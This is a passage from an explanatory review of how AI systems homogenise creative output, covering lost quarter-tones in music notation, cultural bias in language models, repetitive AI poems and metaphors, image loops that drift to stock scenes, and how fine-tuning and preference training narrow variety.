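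Whole-number pitches also distort slides between notes. If a singer glides from D to E over half a second, the pitch passes through every value from 62 to 64, but whole numbers reduce the glide to three separate notes, D, E♭ and E. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) describes this limit in its own model, which cannot express Persian quarter-tones, the finer steps of Turkish makam or the gliding ornaments of South Indian Carnatic music. More precise pitch numbers would not solve every problem. Iranian singers use an ornament called tahrir, with sudden jumps in pitch whose exact size matters less than the shape of the movement. *Automatic Transcription of Microtonal Free-Rhythm Vocal Music* (2026) marks these jumps with arrowheads that point up or down.

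MIDI is only partly responsible for the loss of quarter-tones, because it has a separate instruction for bending a note. *Radif Corpus* (Kanani, O'Leary and McDermott, 2025) uses this instruction to store 228 pieces of Iranian classical music with their quarter-tones. It writes the half-flat E as an E♭ with an upward bend of 2,048 units. A model loses the quarter-tones only if its vocabulary leaves out the bends.

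Rhythm can change in a similar way. *BERT-like Pre-training for Symbolic Piano Music Classification Tasks* (2021) follows a common scheme that divides each bar into 16 steps. In a 4/4 bar at 120 beats per minute, each step lasts 0.125 seconds. Suppose a singer slows down gradually, with notes of 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60 seconds. Rounded to the grid, the notes last 0.5, 0.5 and 0.625 seconds, so the gradual slowing becomes two equal notes and a longer one. The grid also places a downbeat every two seconds, even if the music has no downbeats.

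Much Iranian classical music has long and short notes in fairly stable proportions but no regular bars. When Kanani and colleagues converted their pieces to standard notation, the software produced time signatures such as 342/8, in effect one very long bar. The researchers also left out the ornaments to keep the data simple, so even a collection made for this music omits part of it.

These limits apply to models that generate notes and language models that compose in text notation. They also apply in part to YuE2, which writes a score before it produces sound. About half of the music-generation papers that Mehta and colleagues surveyed used notes or notation. MusicGen and Google's Lyria RealTime generate audio directly, without a fixed list of twelve pitches. Suno and Mureka do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders cannot rule out a notation step. Notation does not explain every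 loss. MIDI can store an open fifth, so it did not force the triads that musicians got when they asked for Cantonese opera.

An audio model can still learn to default to Western tuning. *MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Lyria RealTime, which generates music continuously while its prompt changes. The researchers replayed one recorded keyboard performance through their system, three times with prompts that described maqam bayati and three times with prompts that named a generic Western scale. Even with the Western prompts, 14.9% of the short slices of melody they analysed were more than a third of a semitone from any piano key, as one would expect with slides and vibrato. The maqam prompts raised this to 22.4%.

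With the maqam prompts, 59.4% of the slices near the second note of the mode were close to the half-flat pitch, compared with 24.1% with the Western prompts. But the number of half-flat slices was almost the same, about 386 against 369, because the melody spent much less time near that note with the maqam prompts, 650 slices against 1,530. The maqam prompts seem to have removed many ordinary E♭s and Es without adding many half-flat notes. Du and colleagues likewise conclude that the model bends towards the quarter-tone but does not hold it as a stable note. They had no panel of maqam musicians to judge whether the result sounded expressive or merely out of tune.

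An interface cannot get a quarter-tone from a model that has only twelve pitches per octave. An audio model can produce one, but a stable quarter-tone scale may require further training on music that uses it.

### What language models know and rate highly

Language models influence AI music when they write prompts, as Gemini did for GlobalDISCO, or compose in notation. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral for the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other musicians, and then for their countries. Western countries, especially the United States, dominated the lists, while Asia and Africa hardly appeared. Asking in Chinese or Spanish shifted the results only slightly towards places where people speak those languages.

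The lists alone are weak evidence of prejudice, since a "Top 100" can reasonably mean the most famous. Kruspe also had the models rate each country's music for qualities such as creativity and complexity. Western countries again did best, except on "tradition", where countries such as India tended to receive higher ratings. Kruspe suggests that the training texts may discuss music from these countries mainly as folklore. A model with this bias might suggest Indian music for a scene about heritage but not for one about invention.

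A model may get low ratings in a musical style even if it can answer questions about that style correctly. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 language models on 504 multiple-choice questions about Hindustani and Bengali music. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered between 85% and 91% correctly, depending on the question type. Most of the open models scored between 23% and 40%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

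*Voices of Civilizations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models recognise culture from songs in 38 languages. Gemini identified the region 75% of the time from the recording, and 99% when it also had a text about the song. It still got 42% when the researchers replaced the music with noise, so the 75% partly reflects good guessing. All three models tended to do worse on songs in less widely documented languages. If developers used such models to label training music, the labels would be least accurate for the traditions that already have the least data.

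A model's knowledge of a style also did not ensure that it could compose in that style. Kader and colleagues asked nine of the language models for songs in the style of Rabindranath Tagore or Kazi Nazrul Islam, two Bengali poets who each wrote thousands of songs. Three listeners with musical training judged 20 pieces per model. They recognised 95% of Gemini's pieces as South Asian classical music, but only 40% as being in the requested poet's style. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model matched Gemini's 40% on style, although the Qwen model had answered only about a third of the theory questions correctly. Automatic checks did not detect the problem. Another Qwen model kept to the requested scale at least 99% of the time, yet the listeners judged none of its 20 pieces to be in the right style.

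The 40% figure is rough because it comes from only 20 pieces, and the notation may have caused some of the failures. The models wrote in ABC, a text format that cannot represent the glides and fine pitch changes of these songs. The listeners judged only generated pieces, so it is unclear how often they would have recognised a genuine Tagore song played from the same notation.

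## Repetition in AI poems, metaphors and images, and how to measure it

Repetition is easier to measure in text than in music because a program can count words directly instead of estimating keys and metres from sound. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) measured repetition this way in 1.13 million English poems by 16 openly available language models.

### A million poems

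The researchers paired 15 poetic forms, including haiku and couplets, with 248 subjects from the Poetry Foundation's online collection. A single fixed request might have influenced the wording of every poem, so they had 19 models each write a request for every pair. The 16 poem-writing models, none of them a leading commercial system, then answered every request on their standard settings, producing about 70,000 poems each.

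To measure how much vocabulary two poems share, Matthews and Hamilton used the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of distinct content words in the two poems, excluding words such as "the" and "in". The formula divides the number of words that appear in both poems by the number that appear in either.

In the study, OLMo 3.1 produced the prison haiku "Cold stone walls confine / Years stretch thin in silent cells / Hope whispers softly". Llama 3.2, from a different developer, produced "Cold steel walls confine / Shadows dance upon the floor / Freedom's distant dream". The first has 12 content words and the second has 10. They share "cold", "walls" and "confine", so together they have 12 + 10 − 3 = 19 different content words, and their similarity is 3/19, or about 0.16.

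This score looks low on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the opening lines differ by only one word. The measure ignores word order and counts "stone" and "steel" as no more alike than "stone" and "hope". Its scores are mainly useful for comparing groups of poems.

Haiku by the same model on the same subject averaged 0.159, almost the same as the prison pair. Haiku were the most alike of the 15 forms, and couplets were the least alike, at 0.082. Poems in the same form and on the same subject also shared more words when one model wrote them than when different models did, so switching models adds some variety. Matthews and Hamilton did not calculate these scores for human poems, and people writing haiku about prison might also repeat images such as cold walls.

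Some words recurred whatever the subject. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words were common in only one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Openings were repetitive too. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Nobody had asked for titles, but 11 models together titled 1,219 poems "The Weight of Light".

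### Large vocabularies that models rarely use

The researchers also measured how heavily each model relied on its most common words and rhymes. They calculated what share of its total content-word use came from the most common 1% of content words, and did the same for rhyming pairs. For comparison, they repeated both calculations on 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation.

| Share of all use taken by the top 1% | AI models | Human poems |
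|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46–62% | 25% |
| Rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |

The real gap is probably smaller than the one in the table, because each model wrote about fifty times as many poems as the human collection contains. In a small collection, most rhymes occur only once or twice, so the top 1% cannot make up a large share of the total. With fifty times as many poems, the same poets would have had more chances to repeat their favourite rhymes. A random sample of 1,442 poems from each model would have made the comparison fairer. The human poems are also published work by many different poets, and Matthews and Hamilton warn that they represent the high end of human ability.

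Yet the models could rhyme many words. The researchers looked up line endings in a pronouncing dictionary and counted only rhymes between lines no more than two apart. Even by this strict count, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, in roughly 10,000 to 20,000 different pairs. Larger models rhymed more words, but the share of their vocabulary used in rhymes did not clearly depend on size.

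This is mode collapse in the strict sense, because the models concentrate on a few outputs although they can produce many others. Matthews and Hamilton call it laziness. Much of the rare vocabulary is ordinary English, though some is of little use to a poet, such as "unrelentless", which Qwen models used in 20 poems, or stray French words from Ministral. Someone who asks for ten poems will see the common choices and almost none of the rest.

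The models have already learned these rhymes, so changing the request or the sampling method might be enough to make them appear. The study tested neither change, since it used only ordinary requests and fixed settings.

### Measuring similarity of meaning

Jaccard similarity doesn't detect when two answers express the same idea in different words. For that, researchers use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those CLAP makes for sound. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance that Keating and colleagues used for music clips, so identical texts score 1.

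Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this to 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed into a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models and report 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

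Some answers matched exactly. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two models are closely related, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also shared whole phrases in their answers to a request about phone cases.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "Artificial Hivemind" for both repetition within a model and similarity between models, and they put more emphasis on similarity between models. In their results, though, answers from the same model are more alike than answers from different models.

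### What to compare a high score with

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the null baseline, which is the similarity expected without any convergence. This baseline is above zero because two people who each write an English sentence comparing time to something will use some of the same words and the same sentence pattern, even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues randomly paired answers to different requests, and these pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any sensible answers would score above this baseline. A random pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph about oxygen in the air. Any two answers to the same request will be more similar than that because they share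 a topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They used answers from 43 models, shared by the original researchers, and separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 read the answers and assigned each one to a core idea. The second method is the better check, because the first uses the same embeddings to separate the ideas and to measure their similarity.

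Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method, and 32% of them scored above 0.8. By the second method, the median was 0.70 and 20% scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore does not show that two answers contain the same idea.

Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the 32% and 3.1 times the 20%, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested. These ratios are rough because the chart behind the 61.2% seems to count requests by their average similarity rather than individual pairs, in which case that figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 32% and 20%.

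The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because it consists entirely of AI answers. If all models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the baseline includes that style, and comparisons with it understate the convergence. Only human answers to the same requests could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests but did not use them because they suspected most came from AI.

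Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote both the questions and the assistant's replies. They chose 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, most with about three human replies, and had 23 open models answer each one 50 times. They used the same embedding model as the other two studies, so the scores are on the same scale, although the requests differ.

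| Pairs of answers compared | Typical similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas (AI) | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The human figure supports both sides of the dispute. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.86 comes from answering the same request, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. But answers from different models were still 0.09 more similar to one another than answers from different people, and answers from a single model were 0.20 more similar than those from different people.

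The result for single models is the more secure of the two. It held in all 13 languages and with two other embedding models. It also held with a version of Jaccard similarity that compares overlapping runs of four characters, where one model's answers scored 0.275 and different people's scored 0.133. Because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, the researchers repeated the character comparison using only the first 500 characters of each answer, and the gap hardly changed.

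They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between models, so length could account for some of that smaller gap. In Basque the result was reversed, and people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. The single-model comparison sets one model against several people, but one person who answered the same question fifty times might be repetitive too. Davey and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that many people consult the same model, whereas they would otherwise hear from many different humans.

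*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI legal judgments, cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to standard creativity tests were also substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the responses were structured.

### Time as a river

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a chart of 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time, 50 from each of 25 models. The answers appeared to form two groups, a large one of river metaphors and a smaller one of weaver metaphors. To draw such a chart, a program represents each answer as a long list of numbers, then reduces that list to two numbers, which discards most of the information. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar charts for 12 topics, the two numbers captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

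They then asked 15 newer models for the same kind of metaphor, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The older models' answers were even more uniform, with a river in 90.2% of them and weaving, the supposed second group, in only 3.3%.

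So the original description was wrong about the second group, but it did not exaggerate the dominance of the first. To put a number on that dominance, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of metaphors:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use metaphor i. N is 1 if every answer uses the same metaphor and 2 if two metaphors are equally common. Among the 617 answers that chose a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and N was 1.86, so the answers were slightly less varied than an even split between two metaphors.

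The other 132 answers with a usable metaphor listed several options, and 26 of the 37 things that models compared time to appeared only in those lists. Five models produced all of the lists. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one 86% of the time, and OpenAI's models never did. Asking for several candidates at once may therefore bring out ideas that asking for one would miss, which is the principle behind a technique called verbalized sampling.

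Metaphors about time are also unusually repetitive. In a smaller sample, one idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit. The 80% figure could be evidence that they exaggerate this habit only if clearly fewer than 80% of answers in a human sample used a river.

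The researchers labelled only 15 of the 750 answers by hand, and an AI labelled the rest. But anyone can check whether an answer mentions a river. A second AI, which saw only the text, agreed with the river labels for all 100 of the newer answers it checked.

### Rewording the request and changing the sampling

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a different sampling method, min-p, would reduce the repetition. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Min-p discards any candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely candidate's, which was one tenth in this test. Because this removes the most implausible words, users can raise the temperature with less risk of incoherent text.

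With min-p sampling at a high temperature, extreme repetition fell slightly, but most scores stayed above 0.8. The original version of the paper concluded that developers needed "more generalizable solutions" in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods or prompts, and that the paper had not shown that any change in training works better.

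They also doubt that min-p increases variety. In earlier work, Schaeffer and others reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, who had left out a third of the scores. The full data showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. If so, the test used a method that probably does not increase variety.

To test whether changing the prompt's wording would work better, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the 15 models six versions of a request for a metaphor on each of 12 topics. One version added the word "creative". Another began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." A third told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

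Each of the five rewordings usually produced answers with more varied embeddings than the plain request did. The researchers estimate that one model's answers varied in 66% more independent directions with the poet version. That version also produced the shortest answers, so the gain did not come from added length. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, down from 48%.

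The evidence that the models produced more ideas is weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The count understates the improvement if those answers contained rare new ideas, but if they were muddled, the variety came with a loss of quality, which nobody measured. The experiment shows that a simple change in wording can weaken a default, but not that the resulting metaphors are better or that a writer would want them.

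The Hivemind paper was revised in October 2026, the month after the critique, and is now more cautious on all three disputed points. It describes the two groups of time metaphors as "visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and the comparison with unrelated answers as "only a reference for the similarity scale". It also calls sampling and other changes made when a model is used "an important part of the solution", alongside training that would give users variety by default.

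The revision keeps the main claim of a "pronounced" Hivemind effect and does not add human answers for comparison. Davey and colleagues' results make that claim more credible than it was in 2025, though the gap between models and people is much smaller than the difference between 0.8 and 0.1 had implied.

### Images that drift towards stock scenes

The most systematic evidence of repetition in AI images comes from *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), which tested two AI models in a loop. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a written scene, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Each run continued for 100 rounds with no human involvement.

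The researchers used a search program to find 100 starting prompts that were as different as possible. They ran each prompt at seven temperature settings for the describing model, 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military conflict. The picture turned into people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room.

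The final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the descriptions change more from one round to the next, but the runs still ended in the same kinds of scene.

The number 12 is less informative than it sounds. A grouping program will sort any collection of descriptions into groups, and the researchers chose the number beyond which adding more groups helped little. When they analysed each temperature separately, they got between 14 and 20 groups, more than for all the runs together, which shows how imprecise the method is. They also did not group the starting prompts in the same way, so there is no baseline to compare the 12 with. The pictures are better evidence of repetition. Among the 100 final images at one temperature,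 the same bridge, lone tree and room with three tall windows kept appearing, although the starting prompts were very different.

The drift also occurred across other pairs of models. When the researchers combined four image generators with four describing models, the runs again ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, compared with 0.2% for the image generator. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers measured change in the descriptions, not in the pictures. A generator that always painted skies in the same style would not affect the score if the captions never mentioned the sky.

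People's output also drifts over repeated rounds, as the rhythms did in Jacoby and colleagues' tapping experiment. Hintze and colleagues discuss similar studies of stories and drawings passed from person to person, but they did not run the same prompts through a chain of people, so their experiment is not evidence that AI loses variety faster than people would. Each description is limited to 50 words, so it leaves out details that the image generator must fill in with its own defaults. The result applies most directly to automated systems that revise their own work, and less to someone who asks for one picture.

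*ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image generators depict abstract concepts, gives a small example of repetition across separate requests to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The researchers asked it three times for a picture of marriage and three times for one of freedom. Wedding rings and hearts recurred for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom. The paper also shows contrasting pictures of each concept from another model, so other depictions are possible. Three pictures per concept are too few to estimate how often GPT-Image-2 falls back on these symbols, and human illustrators also rely on rings and birds.

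## How training turns a common choice into a dominant one

Frequency in the training data is the simplest explanation for a default, such as 4/4 in songs, but it explained very little when Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested it for stories in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They searched the training text for particular words, which is a more direct check than researchers can make for music.

### Elias and the lighthouse

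Hamilton and Mimno sent five plain requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo 3. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, for a total of 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The researchers identified 11 especially common names, places and occupations, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. A few of these words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary, but each of those appeared in fewer than 7% of the stories.

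The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, publishes the model's training data, so the researchers could search it for the words. They also counted the words in 2,700 recent novels. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in OLMo's web data | Stories in OLMo's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
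| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. Amateur stories on Reddit had rates similar to those in the novels, so the models were not copying amateur writers either.

The post-training data came closer. OLMo 3 went through three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate model to score the answers (Song, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Core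 words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. Overall, 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%) contained one.

The jump from under 4% to 88% still needs explaining. The wording of the requests may account for part of it. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, which users presumably requested, while the stories with core words are mostly among the more generic ones. A bare request like "Write a story" may lead the model to draw mostly on generic examples, so a fairer comparison would use only stories written for equally bare requests. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possible explanation, which they leave for future work. The data also contain copyrighted characters and adult content, and if training steers the model away from both, harmless stories about lighthouse keepers may be among the few left.

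The researchers also counted only the preferred answer in each pair. Preference training learns from the difference between the two answers, so a lighthouse that appears equally often in both would have little effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes the study as tracing the pattern to its source documents, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

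### How a small bonus for the familiar grows

Something in training must amplify certain choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate answers are responsible. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, which the paper calls typicality bias. It expresses the rater's score, or reward, as

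r(t, y) = u(t, y) + α log p₀(y | t)

As before, t is a request and y an output. The term u(t, y) is the real quality of the output. The base model's probability for the output, p₀(y | t), stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give to it. An unbiased rater has an α of zero. (The paper adds a noise term that depends only on the request and cancels out later.)

Preference training looks for new probabilities p(y | t) that make the following as large as possible:

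Σ p(y | t) r(t, y) − β Σ p(y | t) log [p(y | t) / p₀(y | t)]

Both sums run over all outputs. The first is the average reward. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output.

At the best solution, p*, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(t, y) − β log [p*(y | t) / p₀(y | t)] to be the same for every output, which gives

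p*(y | t) ∝ p₀(y | t) × exp(r(t, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing all the values by their sum turns them into probabilities. Replacing r with the two parts of the reward turns the familiarity bonus into an extra power of p₀:

p*(y | t) ∝ p₀(y | t)^γ × exp(u(t, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1. Among equally good outputs, the quality term cancels and only the power remains.

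Suppose the base model gives three equally good endings for a story probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α equals β, so γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first ending was six times as likely as the third and is now 36 times as likely. In the earlier invented example, where post-training raised the share of songs in 4/4 from 90% to 97%, γ would be about 1.6.

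The effect grows with the number of choices in a work. If a story involves ten independent choices like this one, the chance of getting the favourite all ten times rises from 0.6% to 8.6%. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which language models concentrate their probability on a few of the acceptable next words. It shows that small losses of variety at each step multiply over a long text.

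### Evidence that raters favour the familiar

To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and found that raters tended to judge the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* reports that an answer's chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, roughly from 41% to 59%, when its predictability to the base model went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

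The earlier version also reports how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in four preference datasets. Chance would be 50%. The rate was 52% to 56% for summaries rated by people and 56% to 62% for the other three datasets. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those three, so AI judges also seem to favor answers that base models give higher probability.

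This is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear, fluent writing is both more predictable and better, so some of the estimated α may reflect real quality. The estimate also cannot go directly into the formula for γ, because the test used the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer, which grows with length.

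HelpSteer also contains answers from an assistant, and readers may judge fiction differently. A rater who compares two stories might well mark down a cliché, but they see only those two stories and cannot know that thousands of other people are also getting stories with a lighthouse.

Preference training can narrow output even without typicality bias. Suppose 55% of raters prefer ending A to ending B, and the base model finds both equally likely. In the standard model of such comparisons, a 55% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. With β set to 0.1, A becomes exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, times as likely as B. The model then writes A 88% of the time and B only 12% of the time, although 45% of raters prefer B. A lower β makes the split more extreme. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites related results in which common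 training objectives concentrate a model's output despite a penalty for leaving the base model. More ratings would not solve this, because the objective narrows the output even when people's tastes are estimated accurately.

### How much variety each stage removes

In Zhang and colleagues' own test, most of the loss of variety happened before preference training, which suggests that raters' preferences are not the main cause. They measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published version for each training stage. The base model scored 45.4%, the fine-tuned version 20.8% and the preference-trained version 10.8%. Fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons between answers, removed 24.6 percentage points. Preference training then removed another 10, about half of what was left.

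In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss in three lines of OLMo 3 models trained from the same base model. They generated 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each training stage.

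| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on 2.3 million step-by-step reasoning examples from just two other AI models. The Instruct line began with the fine-tuned Think model and continued on a broader mix of examples, including answers from several GPT models. Its variety rose from 38% to 62%, then fell again during preference training. Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The loss evidently is not tied to one stage, and Karouzos and colleagues argue that it depends on the data. Their comparison supports this but does not isolate the effect of the data, because the two lines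 also had different starting points.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on a programming test. A story has no correct answer, so it is harder to judge how much of the loss was worthwhile. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge may favour typical writing, but a gap that large probably reflects real improvement too. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories and won only about half of its comparisons.

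The Think model's stories also used a wider vocabulary than the base model's, even though they were more similar to one another in meaning. Counting distinct words would therefore not have revealed this similarity.

These results could explain how the lighthouse became so common. Typicality bias alone is a poor explanation, because it amplifies whatever was already likely in the starting model's output. The name Elara occurs about once per million words in OLMo's web fiction, so sharpening the base model's probabilities should favour more common names. But preference training usually starts from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had already made Elara a likely name when a request gave no details, later stages could have made it dominant. Hamilton and Mimno tested a Think version of OLMo, the line that loses most of its variety during fine-tuning. Its developers have released a version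 from each stage, so researchers could test this idea by asking each version for stories and counting how many include a lighthouse.

### Fine-tuning can add variety as well as remove it

Skobelev and colleagues dispute the assumption that fine-tuning always narrows a model. They measure concentration by the chance that two independent answers to the same request match:

C = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. For the three story endings, C is 0.46 before the squaring and about 0.65 after it. The ratio R is a model's C divided by the C of the people it should imitate. The model's answers are less varied than theirs when R is above 1 and more varied when R is below 1.

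The researchers gave four small models from Google and Alibaba questions from three large opinion surveys and asked them to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as real respondents, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. Fine-tuning on a small number of human answers made Qwen3.5-2B more repetitive, reaching 2.2 times the human level on an American survey. With more than about 3,000 answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

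The evidence that fine-tuning can produce too much variety is less direct. The two Alibaba models already wrote more varied computer programs than human programmers did before the researchers fine-tuned them. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on an artificial language were also too varied when they had little data. Neither case shows ordinary fine-tuning making a language model's output more varied than human work. The paper does show mathematically that errors from limited data can make output either more or less varied, so fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow it.

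This fits what happened to OLMo. Fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its examples, which is low if they come from two AI models and higher if thousands of people wrote them. Fine-tuning on more varied examples can therefore increase variety. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers and short programs, and matching the variety of human stories or songs would probably take far more examples.

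### Whether music models follow the same pattern

Developers have trained music generators on listeners' preferences, but no known study compares the variety of a model's music before and after this training. The best-documented case is MusicRL, a 2024 system based on Google's MusicLM. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review of the field, MusicRL's developers collected real users' choices between pairs of clips. Audio quality and a good match with the request explained only part of those choices. A liking for familiar music could explain some of the rest, but so could many other aspects of taste.

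*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) presents a newer system that takes a desired preference score as an input along with the text. The paper compares five ways of building the score into the model, using one generated piece per description at each score. This tests whether a higher score produces music that rates better on the preference measure, but not whether pieces for the same description become more alike. The Fréchet Audio Distance improved from 0.377 for the original model to between 0.337 and 0.352. That makes a severe loss of variety less likely, since the measure also penalises reduced spread, but it could miss a shift toward one key or metre.

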